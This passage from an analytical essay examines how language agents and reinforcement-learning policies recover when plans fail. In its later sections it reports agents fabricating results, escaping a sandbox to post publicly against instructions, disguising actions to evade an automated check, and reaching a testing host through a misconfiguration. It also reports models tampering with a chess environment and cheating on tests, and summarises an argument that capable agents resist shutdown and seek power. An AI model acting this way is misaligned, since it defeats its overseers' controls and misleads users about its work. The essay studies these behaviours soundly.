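| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 2 | 100 | 92 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 80 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 23 | 100 | 92 | 98 | 100 |

With the error in its usual place, the two smallest models in the table each responded the same way to every kind of error. Qwen3-8B gave up, and Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again. Qwen3-8B would have appeared to stop appropriately if the test had included only unrecoverable errors, and Llama-3.1-8B would have appeared to persist sensibly towards its goal if it had included only transient and fixable ones.

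When the three larger models read the error in a note, they repeated, corrected or stopped as the error required nearly every time, without advice, so they could distinguish the three kinds of failure. In the usual format, they mostly did not act on this distinction and stopped far too often. A poor score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, but the size of the change between formats also counts against the means-end reading. The cause of the failure and the words describing it were the same in both formats, so an agent that chose its next step according to the cause should have chosen the same step both times.

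Whether Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an error seems to have depended partly on the format of the conversation. When the note ended with an order not to call any tool again, the 8B model never stopped in 60 attempts. When the researchers instead left the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new message from the user, it stopped in 59 of 60. The larger 70B model stopped after 95 percent of unrecoverable errors in the usual format, after 2 percent when the failed call was missing, and after all of them when the note came in a new message.

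Woo and colleagues also added a sentence of advice stating which response was appropriate. With both the note and the advice, every model except Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly at least 98 percent of the time, but the model then only has to follow an instruction. They later built a program that recognises common error messages and adds the note and the advice automatically. On ToolMaze's errors, it raised the pass rate by 14 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion, with most of the gain on transient errors. A version that was always given the correct kind of fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher.

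In the last experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B had to fetch data, write a result to a file and run tests on it. In some runs, the researchers made the data service refuse every request because the agent had no access token. The right response was to report this. Without the added note, the agents reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs. In 5 of the 12, they wrote a result file anyway, with invented results because they never had the data. In all 12 runs with the note, they made one request, reported the refusal and wrote no file.

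Twelve runs is a small sample, but the invented results are informative. An agent that fabricates data achieves the visible part of its goal, a file with a result in it, without the part that made the file useful. Similarly, if the weather service failed and an assistant emailed the colleague a plausible but invented forecast for Beijing, an observer who checked only that the email was sent would count this as a recovery.

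### Switching and looping

Models may handle injected faults badly because the faults are artificial, but this cannot explain poor handling of errors that the models cause themselves. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and a large collection of specialised tools. They then analysed 6,617 errors that the agents made, such as leaving out a required input. Their four measures, with the results across all the models tested, are as follows.

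| Measure | Definition | Result (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | How often the action after a failure differs from the failed one | 32.9 |
| Tuning | How often a call to the same tool with changed inputs then works | 6.6 |
| Switching | How often a change to another tool or approach then works | 15.3 |
| Loop escape | How often the agent avoids repeating the identical action and failing again | 35.7 |

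A loop escape rate of 35.7 percent means that after nearly two thirds of failures, the agent repeated the same action and failed again. Comparing this with the adaptation rate suggests that only about one exact repeat in 25 worked. So almost all the failures were systematic, and the agents were retrying where it rarely helped.

The measures cover only the action immediately after a failure, so they miss an agent that recovers two steps later. They also count a switch as successful if the next call runs without an error, even if the result doesn't help with the task.

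The 35.7 percent summarises a group of models that ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, to open models with 4 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues do not break it down by model, but other figures suggest that the weaker models did most of the looping. Qwen3-VL-8B made an average of 16.6 tool calls per task and solved 23 percent, while GPT-5 made 3.4 calls and solved 41 percent.

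Shen and colleagues also measured how often an agent took a correct step immediately after a mistake at different points in the task. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate fell from 29 percent early in the task to 10 percent and stayed low. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 40 to 57 percent by the seventh step, dropped to 9 percent over the next two steps, then rose to 63 percent. Swings this large could come from small numbers of errors at each point. Still, the stronger model recovered from mistakes often enough that a fixed habit of repeating cannot fully explain its behavior.

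## What reinforcement-learning policies do when a plan fails

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's contrast between language agents and reinforcement-learning policies also depends on how those policies respond to obstacles. Some of them recover better than the argument implies.

### Recovering without registering a failure

A robot crossing a tiled floor to a door can use a table as its policy, with an arrow for each tile showing which way to move. If someone carries the robot to another tile, it follows the arrow there and still reaches the door. It needs no record of the interruption, because each move depends only on where it is now. A walking robot that steps sideways when shoved, or a gripper that reaches again for a dropped block, may work the same way. CLIPort, the network that beat Inner Monologue on familiar tasks by taking a new image before every movement, also worked this way.

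This kind of recovery fails when a failed action doesn't change what the robot sees. If a pane of glass separates two tiles, the robot drives into it, stays on the same tile, reads the same arrow and drives into it again. Any policy with neither memory nor randomness would repeat this forever. A policy that moved sideways one time in ten would get the robot off the tile after ten attempts on average, but it would still be retrying blindly. To do something else because the last move failed, the robot needs some memory of that move.

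Many reinforcement-learning agents have a memory, often a network that carries information from one step to the next. Whether they use it to respond to failures depends on what they learned in training.

### Model-free and model-based control

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan used two kinds of reinforcement learning to explain why rats sometimes stop working for food that has made them ill and sometimes carry on. A model-free controller stores a value for each action, based on how well the action has turned out before. A common rule for updating the value *Q* of action *a* in situation *s* is

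*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward that followed, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The number α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The controller stores only how good the action has been, not what it leads to.

A model-based controller stores the probability *P* that an action leads to each situation, along with what each situation is worth, *R*. It works out the value when it needs it:

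*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)[*R*(*s*′) + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Suppose pressing a lever always produces a pellet worth 1, so that a model-based and a model-free controller both value pressing at 1. Illness then reduces the pellet's worth to 0. The model-based controller calculates the value of pressing from the pellet's current worth, so that value drops to 0 before the rat presses again. The model-free controller's stored value stays at 1 until the rat presses again. If the lever now delivers nothing, the stored value falls with each press, but it falls just as fast in rats that still like pellets. A difference in pressing between rats that still like pellets and rats that don't is therefore a sign of model-based control. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has both controllers and relies on the one whose estimates are more certain. Stored values become more reliable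 with practice, which would explain why heavily trained rats may keep working for food they no longer want.

When someone blocks a path, a model-based controller can change one entry in its map and work out a new route at once, but a model-free controller has to relearn its values step by step as it revisits the places leading up to the block.

The devaluation test is hard to apply to an artificial policy. A rat can discover that pellets now make it sick, but developers usually freeze a policy's weights after training, and many policies do not receive the reward as an input. Such a policy has no way to detect that an outcome has lost its value, so its failure to adjust would be uninformative, as it would be for a rat that never got to taste the pellets again.

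The label "model-free" describes how an agent learns, so it doesn't determine what the agent's network contains. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a model-free agent as one without an explicit world model and ask whether such an agent can still learn to plan.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small grid onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent uses a DeepMind network design called DRC. The network has a memory laid out like the board and does three rounds of computation before each move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves.

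Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's memory. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's memory than with the board alone, so the memory contained information about future moves that the probes could not easily extract from the board.

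Together, the predictions form a route for each box, and the routes can change before the agent moves. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it. Over the next few rounds of computation, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its plans became more accurate as it waited.

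Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect behaviour by editing the agent's memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added signals meaning "never go here" along the short route and a signal pointing down the long one. Edits to the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases.

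The agent was also tested on levels where a wall appeared partway through and blocked the obvious route for a box, which had not happened in training. In the examples shown, the agent forms a new plan. The test is close to Tolman and Honzik's maze, but a few chosen examples do not show how often the agent succeeds.

A second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), worked out how a network of the same design revises its plans. Particular parts of the network's memory, which the study calls path channels, each represent movement in one direction. Signals spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. If two routes remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

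Wiping what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent. Wiping a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3 percent, whereas wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The network's training was model-free, but its weights also encode part of a model, namely where a box ends up after a push, which is part of *P* in the model-based formula.

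This is good evidence that a policy can keep the same goal and choose between ways of reaching it without language. But Sokoban is a favourable case, because the whole board is visible, the rules never change, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Most of the revisions happened before the agent acted, so they were not responses to a failed action. Bush and colleagues found some signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they did not establish whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

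The network's goal also differed slightly from the one it was trained on. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, so the agent should have preferred short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not register a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The mismatch does no harm here, but it shows that a policy can plan well for something other than its exact reward.

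### Trying things out in XLand

XLand is a simulated 3D world that DeepMind built to train agents on a very large range of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), each agent has a first-person view of the world and gets a goal built from simple relations, such as a black pyramid being near a yellow sphere. The agent earns reward for every moment the goal holds, but it never sees the reward, so it has to recognise success from what it sees in the world.

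Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with each generation after the first learning initially from the best agent of the previous one. A program kept choosing new tasks to suit the agents' current ability. The final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could have solved. This is a low standard, but the tasks covered a wide range of unfamiliar games.

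In one test, the agent had to get near a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that could not occur in training. It looked for a ramp, then started throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it.

Stooke and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or it may have learned to move objects around when it had no better plan. The slab probably landed in position by luck, but the agent then had to stop throwing, freeze the slab and climb it, which blind retrying does not explain.

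In another test, the agent had to place three cubes so that the purple one was near both the black and the yellow, with the black and yellow kept apart. It repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them until it found a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds. It then looked again and left the cubes alone. The rearranging looks like retrying, but the agent itself recognised when to stop. GPT-4 could not do this with its own graph colourings, and a language agent usually relies on a scaffold to decide when to stop.

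The closest thing to a devaluation test was an experiment on 500 simple tasks. A third of the way through an extended episode, the researchers switched the agent's goal, something that had never happened in training. The agent then scored almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory had just been wiped and that had seen only the new goal, so it did not keep pursuing the old goal out of habit. However, the rat experiments changed what the animals knew about the food, while this one changed the instruction, so a model-free policy that had learned a separate habit for each instruction would also pass.

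### Learning from one trial to the next

DeepMind's later agent AdA had to discover the rules of its world by trial and error. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules to XLand that turn objects into other objects when, for example, they come close together. A task could hide some of its rules. Each task consisted of one or more trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory. Its weights stayed fixed throughout the test, as a language model's do in Reflexion.

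The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that were not in its training set, giving it between 1 and 13 trials on each. More trials improved its score on over 80 percent of the tasks.

These scores are better evidence of informed retrying than most results for language agents, because they count only the last trial. Blind retrying raises the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, but it doesn't make the last attempt any better than the first. The improvement must have come from information that AdA carried over from earlier trials. AdA could see which trial it was on, so it might have performed below its ability until the last one. But when it had only one trial, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so it was not underperforming in that setting.

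In one task, AdA had to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination could lead to a dead end. It tried different pairs in the early trials and, once it had found the solution, collected the right objects more directly in later ones. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version given extra training on the test tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA and human players improved with practice at similar rates. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

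AdA is not purely model-free, because its learning algorithm trains a small model to predict rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead. The agent also receives its previous reward as an input. But it learned without human text, and it adapts without writing a diagnosis of what went wrong. Its ability to adapt depended heavily on the type of memory. Networks that could look back at individual earlier moments adapted in these tasks, but a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, could not.

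### The wrong goal and the wrong means

The best-known evidence for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's side is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who ran the keys-and-chests experiment, also tested a policy on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy often ran past it to the end.

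The policy pursued the wrong goal, but it still got past the obstacles in its way. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level had earned the same reward in training, so training had not taught the policy to distinguish the two goals. With a language agent, a user could specify the goal by instructing it to fetch the coin. That is an advantage in specifying goals, but it does not show that the language agent is any better at finding another route when something blocks the first.

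The XLand agent's failures are more relevant to that question. In one test, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. There were no inescapable pits in its training, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent assumed it could not get trapped. It also failed when it had to build several ramps, although it had managed to build one.

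In a third failure, the agent had to lure another player onto a particular floor. The other player was trying to stay close to the agent, so the agent only needed to walk there, but it never experimented enough to find this out. After 100 million more training steps on this task, about half an hour of computing, it succeeded consistently. The network could learn the solution, but it did so through retraining rather than by replanning during the game.

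AdA had a similar weakness. It could not solve a task that involved using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations rarely came up in its training.

These failures resemble those of the small language model that kept choosing familiar actions after researchers changed Minecraft's rules. Both agents did badly where the test differed from what they had learned. Human text covers far more situations than one simulator does, so fewer tests are new to a language model than to a reinforcement-learning policy.

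### The diamond comparison

Minecraft seems to offer a direct comparison, because researchers have used both kinds of agent to find diamonds. The table gives the results that Wang, Cai and colleagues report for DEPS and for earlier agents.

| Agent | Success (percent) | Time allowed | How it learned, and other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 0.59 | 10 minutes | Language model as planner, controller trained by imitation |
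| VPT | 20 | 20 minutes | About 70,000 hours of human play, then reinforcement learning with a hand-designed reward |
| DreamerV3 | 2 | Not given | Trained from scratch with a learned world model, in a version with easier-to-break blocks |
| Earlier agents | about 0.1 | 15 minutes | Reinforcement learning with rewards designed for the task |

Wang, Cai and colleagues call DEPS's result "on-par" with the others. VPT succeeded about 34 times as often, though it had twice as much time and was specialised for this task, whereas DEPS used the same system for 71 tasks.

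None of the numbers measures replanning alone. VPT had learned from people, and DreamerV3 learned a world model, so neither is pure model-free reinforcement learning. DEPS's planner had learned about Minecraft's recipes from text, but its controller had to find and mine the materials with the same kind of mouse and keyboard actions a human player uses.

As on the iron-stage tasks, the controller seems to have been the main obstacle. DEPS got the diamond 50 percent of the time in the text-only game, where it needed no controller. In the graphical game, its success rate was 0.59 percent in the headline result and 1.84 percent with a different controller and a different version of the game. Replanning mattered to the headline result, since DEPS never succeeded with five or fewer rounds of replanning. But a 0.59 percent success rate is too low to show much about how replanning helped.

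A comparison with Voyager would be even less fair, because Voyager's programs call ready-made functions for mining and crafting. To compare the two kinds of agent fairly, researchers would have to give them the same controls and time, then block the usual way of getting a material.

Learned Minecraft agents have also improved since then. Dreamer 4, a successor from 2025, was trained on recordings of human play and learned to get diamonds by practising inside its own learned simulation of the game.

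### Training language models to recover

Reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents have become harder to separate, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too. Bush and colleagues compare their Sokoban agent's changes of plan to the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself while reasoning. Some developers now use this training specifically to teach models to recover from failure.

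*Agent-Reflex*, from October 2026, describes one such method. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and 557 simulated services, such as hotel booking and stock-market data. To make the faults realistic, they collected 24,510 error messages from agents working on existing benchmarks and sorted them into eight families. The most common were unavailable servers (33.6 percent), denied permissions (17.9 percent) and timeouts (14.7 percent). Based on the researchers' description of each family, about half of the errors might go away if the agent waited and tried again.

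Nine language models then attempted tasks in these services while the scaffold injected faults. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules. One rule for hotel booking is to reread the booking record, because creating a payment link does not mean anyone has paid.

In the next stage, Qwen3-8B resumed each failed attempt from just before its first mistake, with the relevant rule in its prompt. If it completed the task, the researchers trained it to produce the same continuation without the rule. The model also practised restarting the whole task with the rule, and continuing after a simulated user had corrected it. Including ordinary successes, this produced 54,000 training examples.

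The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each task, two of them with injected faults, and a program scored the results. If an attempt scored *R*, and the eight scores had mean μ and standard deviation σ, training made its actions more or less likely according to

(*R* − μ) / σ.

This number is the same for every action in an attempt, so it does not identify the good ones. To get a more detailed signal, the researchers measured how much a recovery rule would have changed the probability of each token *a* that the model had written after the text *h*:

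Δ = log π(*a* | *h*, rule) − log π(*a* | *h*).

Training then gave more weight to tokens that the rule made more likely. After training, the model works without the rules.

The researchers tested the model on AgentNoiseBench, which adds confusing users and faulty tool results to existing tasks. The table compares its scores on simulated customer service with those of three other models. EnvScaler-8B was also trained from Qwen3-8B, but in simulated services without injected faults.

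| Model | Nothing added | Faulty tools | Confusing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 26.2 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 37.9 | 20.8 | 33.4 |
| Agent-Reflex-8B | 62.1 | 38.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 72.0 |

The results suggest that the trained model handles faults better largely because it is better at the tasks in general. With faulty tools, the untrained model kept 54 percent of its ordinary score, the trained model kept 62 percent, and GPT-5.2, which had no part in this training, kept 75 percent. These ratios are rough because the benchmark scores runs with faults more strictly.

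The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The next table gives average scores with faults for customer service tasks and for a harder set that includes deliveries and travel booking.

| Version | Customer service | Deliveries and travel |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without continuing from just before a mistake | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Without restarting tasks with a rule | 42.4 | 10.2 |
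| Without user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Without the token-level signal | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 20.2 | 4.4 |

Continuing from just before a mistake helped most, but the model kept more than four fifths of its gain on customer service without it. The parts may overlap, or much of the gain may come from something they share, such as practice at completing tasks. To find out, the researchers would have to train the same model for as long on the same tasks without faults. EnvScaler-8B is the closest comparison, at 27.1 and 9.3, but its training data was different.

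Training on corrected failures is not enough alone. The researchers reproduced Agent-R, an older method that trains a model on failed attempts with corrections spliced in. The resulting model scored 20.0 on customer service and 2.4 on the harder tasks, no better than the untrained model.

The faults derailed the trained model in 28.5 percent of its runs, compared with 44.8 percent for EnvScaler-8B and 56.1 percent for the untrained model. The researchers conclude that it learned to repair failures rather than to tolerate them. However, the benchmark gives credit only to runs that a fault never derailed, so an agent that went wrong, noticed and recovered would score nothing. The result is therefore better evidence that the model responds well to a fault immediately than that it can recover from its own mistakes.

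The fault injection method may also have rewarded simple retrying. Each tool result had a separate 20 percent chance of being replaced by an error, so a model that learned to ignore errors and repeat the same call would have gotten through about 80 percent of the time. This was true even after errors such as "permission denied", where repeating a request should be useless.

Even so, the model could already recover in the cases it learned from once it had the right hint, much as Claude Opus 5.5 could in LEAF. The model itself wrote every corrected continuation used in training, with either a rule or a simulated user's correction in the prompt, and training taught it to recover without the rules. A stronger model diagnosed the failures by comparing them with successes afterwards.

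Training a model on faults makes its behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that waits after one error and switches tools after another may have worked out the cause, or it may have learned a separate rule for each error. A response that fits the failure is therefore weaker evidence of means-end reasoning in a model that has been trained on faults than in one that has not.

Faults unlike those in training are more informative. In the tests with faulty tools, the trained model's lead was largest when a tool returned a normal-looking result that contained a misleading suggestion. None of the eight families of error injected in training resembled this, so the model had learned more than how to respond to particular error codes. But some of the recovery rules told agents to check returned data against the request, so the model may have been applying general advice that another model had written.

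## Agents in real use, and the argument about power-seeking

On long tasks, agents run into obstacles that no researcher put there, so developers are less likely to have trained them on the right response. Most accounts of how they respond are anecdotes, which people recorded because something remarkable happened. But these accounts cover hours or days of continuous work, often by much stronger models than those in most of the controlled experiments.

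### Stuck in Pokémon

In the Pokémon games, the player walks a character through towns and caves, and often finds the way blocked until they have done an errand elsewhere. In 2025, Claude and Gemini played the games on live streams. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran the Claude stream, and Joel Z, an engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the Gemini one.

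*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that Claude spent 78 hours of its second run in Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels. It walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and inched along solid walls looking for exits. It kept taking a short route that led into a trap instead of the longer one that led out. It did escape, but in 78 hours an agent could find an exit by chance. The run later failed because Claude kept repeating the same few actions when it needed to talk to a character called Bill.

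In the original game, which Gemini was playing, its worst obstacle was a thirsty guard, whom the player can get past by giving him a drink from a vending machine. Later remakes require tea instead, an item the original does not contain. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) describes how Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea. On a second run, an instruction to disregard prior knowledge helped only partly. Gemini also kept a written list of goals, and once a false goal was on the list, the model became fixated on it. This kind of persistence keeps an agent from finding another solution.

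Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), adds that once the model's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this anecdotal, but it fits the copying that Gumaan measured in tiny models.

Gemini eventually finished the game, with a lot of help from its scaffold. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the scaffold. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised the first one's play and pointed out false beliefs. Other copies, with specialised prompts, planned walking routes and solved boulder puzzles that resemble Sokoban. Joel Z also kept changing the scaffold during the run, so some of the new routes came after a person had seen where the agent was stuck.

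Newer models play much better, which again raises the question of how much they are remembering. *The Brave Wanderer*, a first-hand account from 2026, attributes half of Claude Fable 5's fluency in one Pokémon game to memorised walkthroughs. The model had written down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. The author therefore moved the same model and scaffold to a fan-made game from January 2026 that the model could not recite. This is a sensible version of the test with unfamiliar rules, although a fan-made Pokémon game still shares many conventions with the official ones.

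### Coding agents that do not stop

Some recent agents try too many new things, which is the opposite of Claude's problem in front of Bill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they work in. This one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

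In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and posted its results on the website. In another case, an automated check blocked its attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model disguised the feature that had triggered the check and tried again, writing that it was doing this to get past the check.

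An hour of looking for a gap could be mostly trial and error. The disguise is better evidence that the model worked out why it was blocked, because the model changed exactly what had caused the block. Its behaviour seems less purposeful in another case, where a resource it had been using disappeared and it started exploring other machines, without good reason according to OpenAI. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so an agent that crosses a boundary may have forgotten the rule.

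Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). They took programming tasks that agents could otherwise solve and added one of twelve realistic blockers that only outside help could remove. In each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it needed help. This evidence usually appeared within a few steps, but the agents rarely acted on it. They carried on too long, tried undesirable workarounds and claimed successes that the record did not support. When agents did ask for help, they reliably identified the blocker.

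However, it is hard to be sure that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) collected successful runs of each task, identified the tools used in all of them, and removed those tools. But a tool used in every recorded success may still be unnecessary. An agent that completed the task without it would have shown flexible means-end reasoning, but might be marked down for not judging the task impossible.

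Ordinary users report similar behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 43 percent of them as overeagerness, 6.6 percent as unauthorised access and 1.2 percent as tampering with tests. It rated 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

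### Unintended ways to the stated outcome

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *o1 system card* from September 2024, a report on safety tests of the company's first reasoning models. In a security exercise, a version of o1-preview without its final safety training had to retrieve hidden text from a target computer, but a bug had kept the target from starting. When the model could not connect, it looked for the reason and found that a misconfiguration let it reach the system running the exercise. It tried briefly to repair the target, failed, and then used its access to that system to get the text another way.

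OpenAI considered the model's behavior benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting. It said the example also reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model had gathered more resources when its assigned goal proved impossible.

This was one of a great many attempts, as the models had up to 12 tries at each of more than a hundred challenges. In the same tests, OpenAI saw agents fail to change strategy when their first one failed. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports the same weakness in the final o1 model, but no reward hacking (satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose) on these tasks.

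*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36 percent of 123 runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents programming tasks that they can pass only by violating the instructions. The tasks are ordinary ones in which either one test's expected result has been changed or two tests have been made to contradict each other. If the instructions ask for a function that adds numbers but a test expects two plus two to be five, an agent might cheat by treating that input as a special case. The leading models of 2025 cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment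 Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that set up software projects and warns that failures hidden behind passing tests can go undetected.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that every model tested tried to cheat on some security exercises, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI concludes that training methods substantially shape this behaviour. In the most striking case, an exercise was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured, and the model used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed and set off an alarm.

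By December 2026, models differed greatly in how often they cheated on ordinary tasks. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the rates for other models: 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0 to 19.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

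### New means or learned shortcuts?

In some ways, the security exercise is better evidence of means-end flexibility than any repaired Minecraft recipe. No error message contained the workaround, and the people who designed the exercise did not know it existed. The model came across it while investigating a fault, saw how it could serve the original goal, and used it. The model got little more help than a placebo notice that the attempt had failed would have given it.

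However, a model can also learn cheating as a habit. Developers train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests. If special-casing a test sometimes earned the reward, training will have made special-casing more likely, whether or not the model ever worked out that it couldn't pass honestly. Such a model resembles the frog with a second reflex. The Gray Swan results partly support this explanation, because the scenarios are ordinary tasks and an agent may cheat on them without having hit any obstacle. In one, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, but it wasn't recovering from a failure.

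In a milder example from the o1-preview system card, most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found to the harder security challenges were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. The shortcuts were already available, so the models did not have to fail at another approach before taking them.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving an agent both the solvable and the impossible version of each task. An agent that special-cases tests equally often in both is not responding to the obstacle. If it does so only in the impossible version, its behaviour depends on the obstacle, though it may just have learned to cheat after several honest failures. *Truthgate* (2026) includes both kinds of task, but it counts a pass on the original version as honest by definition, so it would not detect cheating on solvable tasks. The paper describes most of the observed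 cheating as opportunistic.

It would be more informative to close one shortcut and see whether the agent finds another. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built detectable shortcuts into command-line tasks and varied how much the prompt revealed about them, partly to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it does not mention. If an agent responded to a ban on one shortcut by inventing a different one, its behavior would be much harder to explain as habit.

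### From recovery to power-seeking

Nate Soares connects persistence with goals in his November 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. The first five steps below are his. The sixth adds instrumental convergence, which extends the argument to power-seeking.

1. Long, difficult tasks in the real world keep producing obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish such tasks reliably, an agent has to keep returning to the same target and find ways past the obstacles.
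3. An agent that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, despite many kinds of obstacle, "wants" that outcome in a behavioural sense.
4. The outcome it wants need not be the one its developers trained it for, or the one its user requested.
5. When people try to shut the agent down, they are one more obstacle, and it will tend to find a way past them.
6. Resources and access are useful for almost any target, so it will tend to acquire them.

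"Wanting" here implies nothing about feelings or inner states. In an example Soares borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The first step is hard to dispute. The Pokémon runs fit the second, since Claude made poor progress on a long task largely because it could not get past obstacles. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a preliminary correlation of 0.95 between a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, and performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But stronger models tend to score higher on almost everything, and three other simple tests also correlated above 0.8.

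The second step also doesn't specify which part of the system keeps returning to the target. In the early agents it was mostly the scaffold, and Voyager's scaffold also determined when to abandon a task. A model that suggests a way past an obstacle whenever a program prompts it doesn't have to want anything between prompts. In that case, only the model and scaffold together might count as wanting the outcome in Soares's sense. This objection is weaker for OpenAI's long-running model, which kept going for an hour where earlier models had stopped.

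### How much does a model want its goal?

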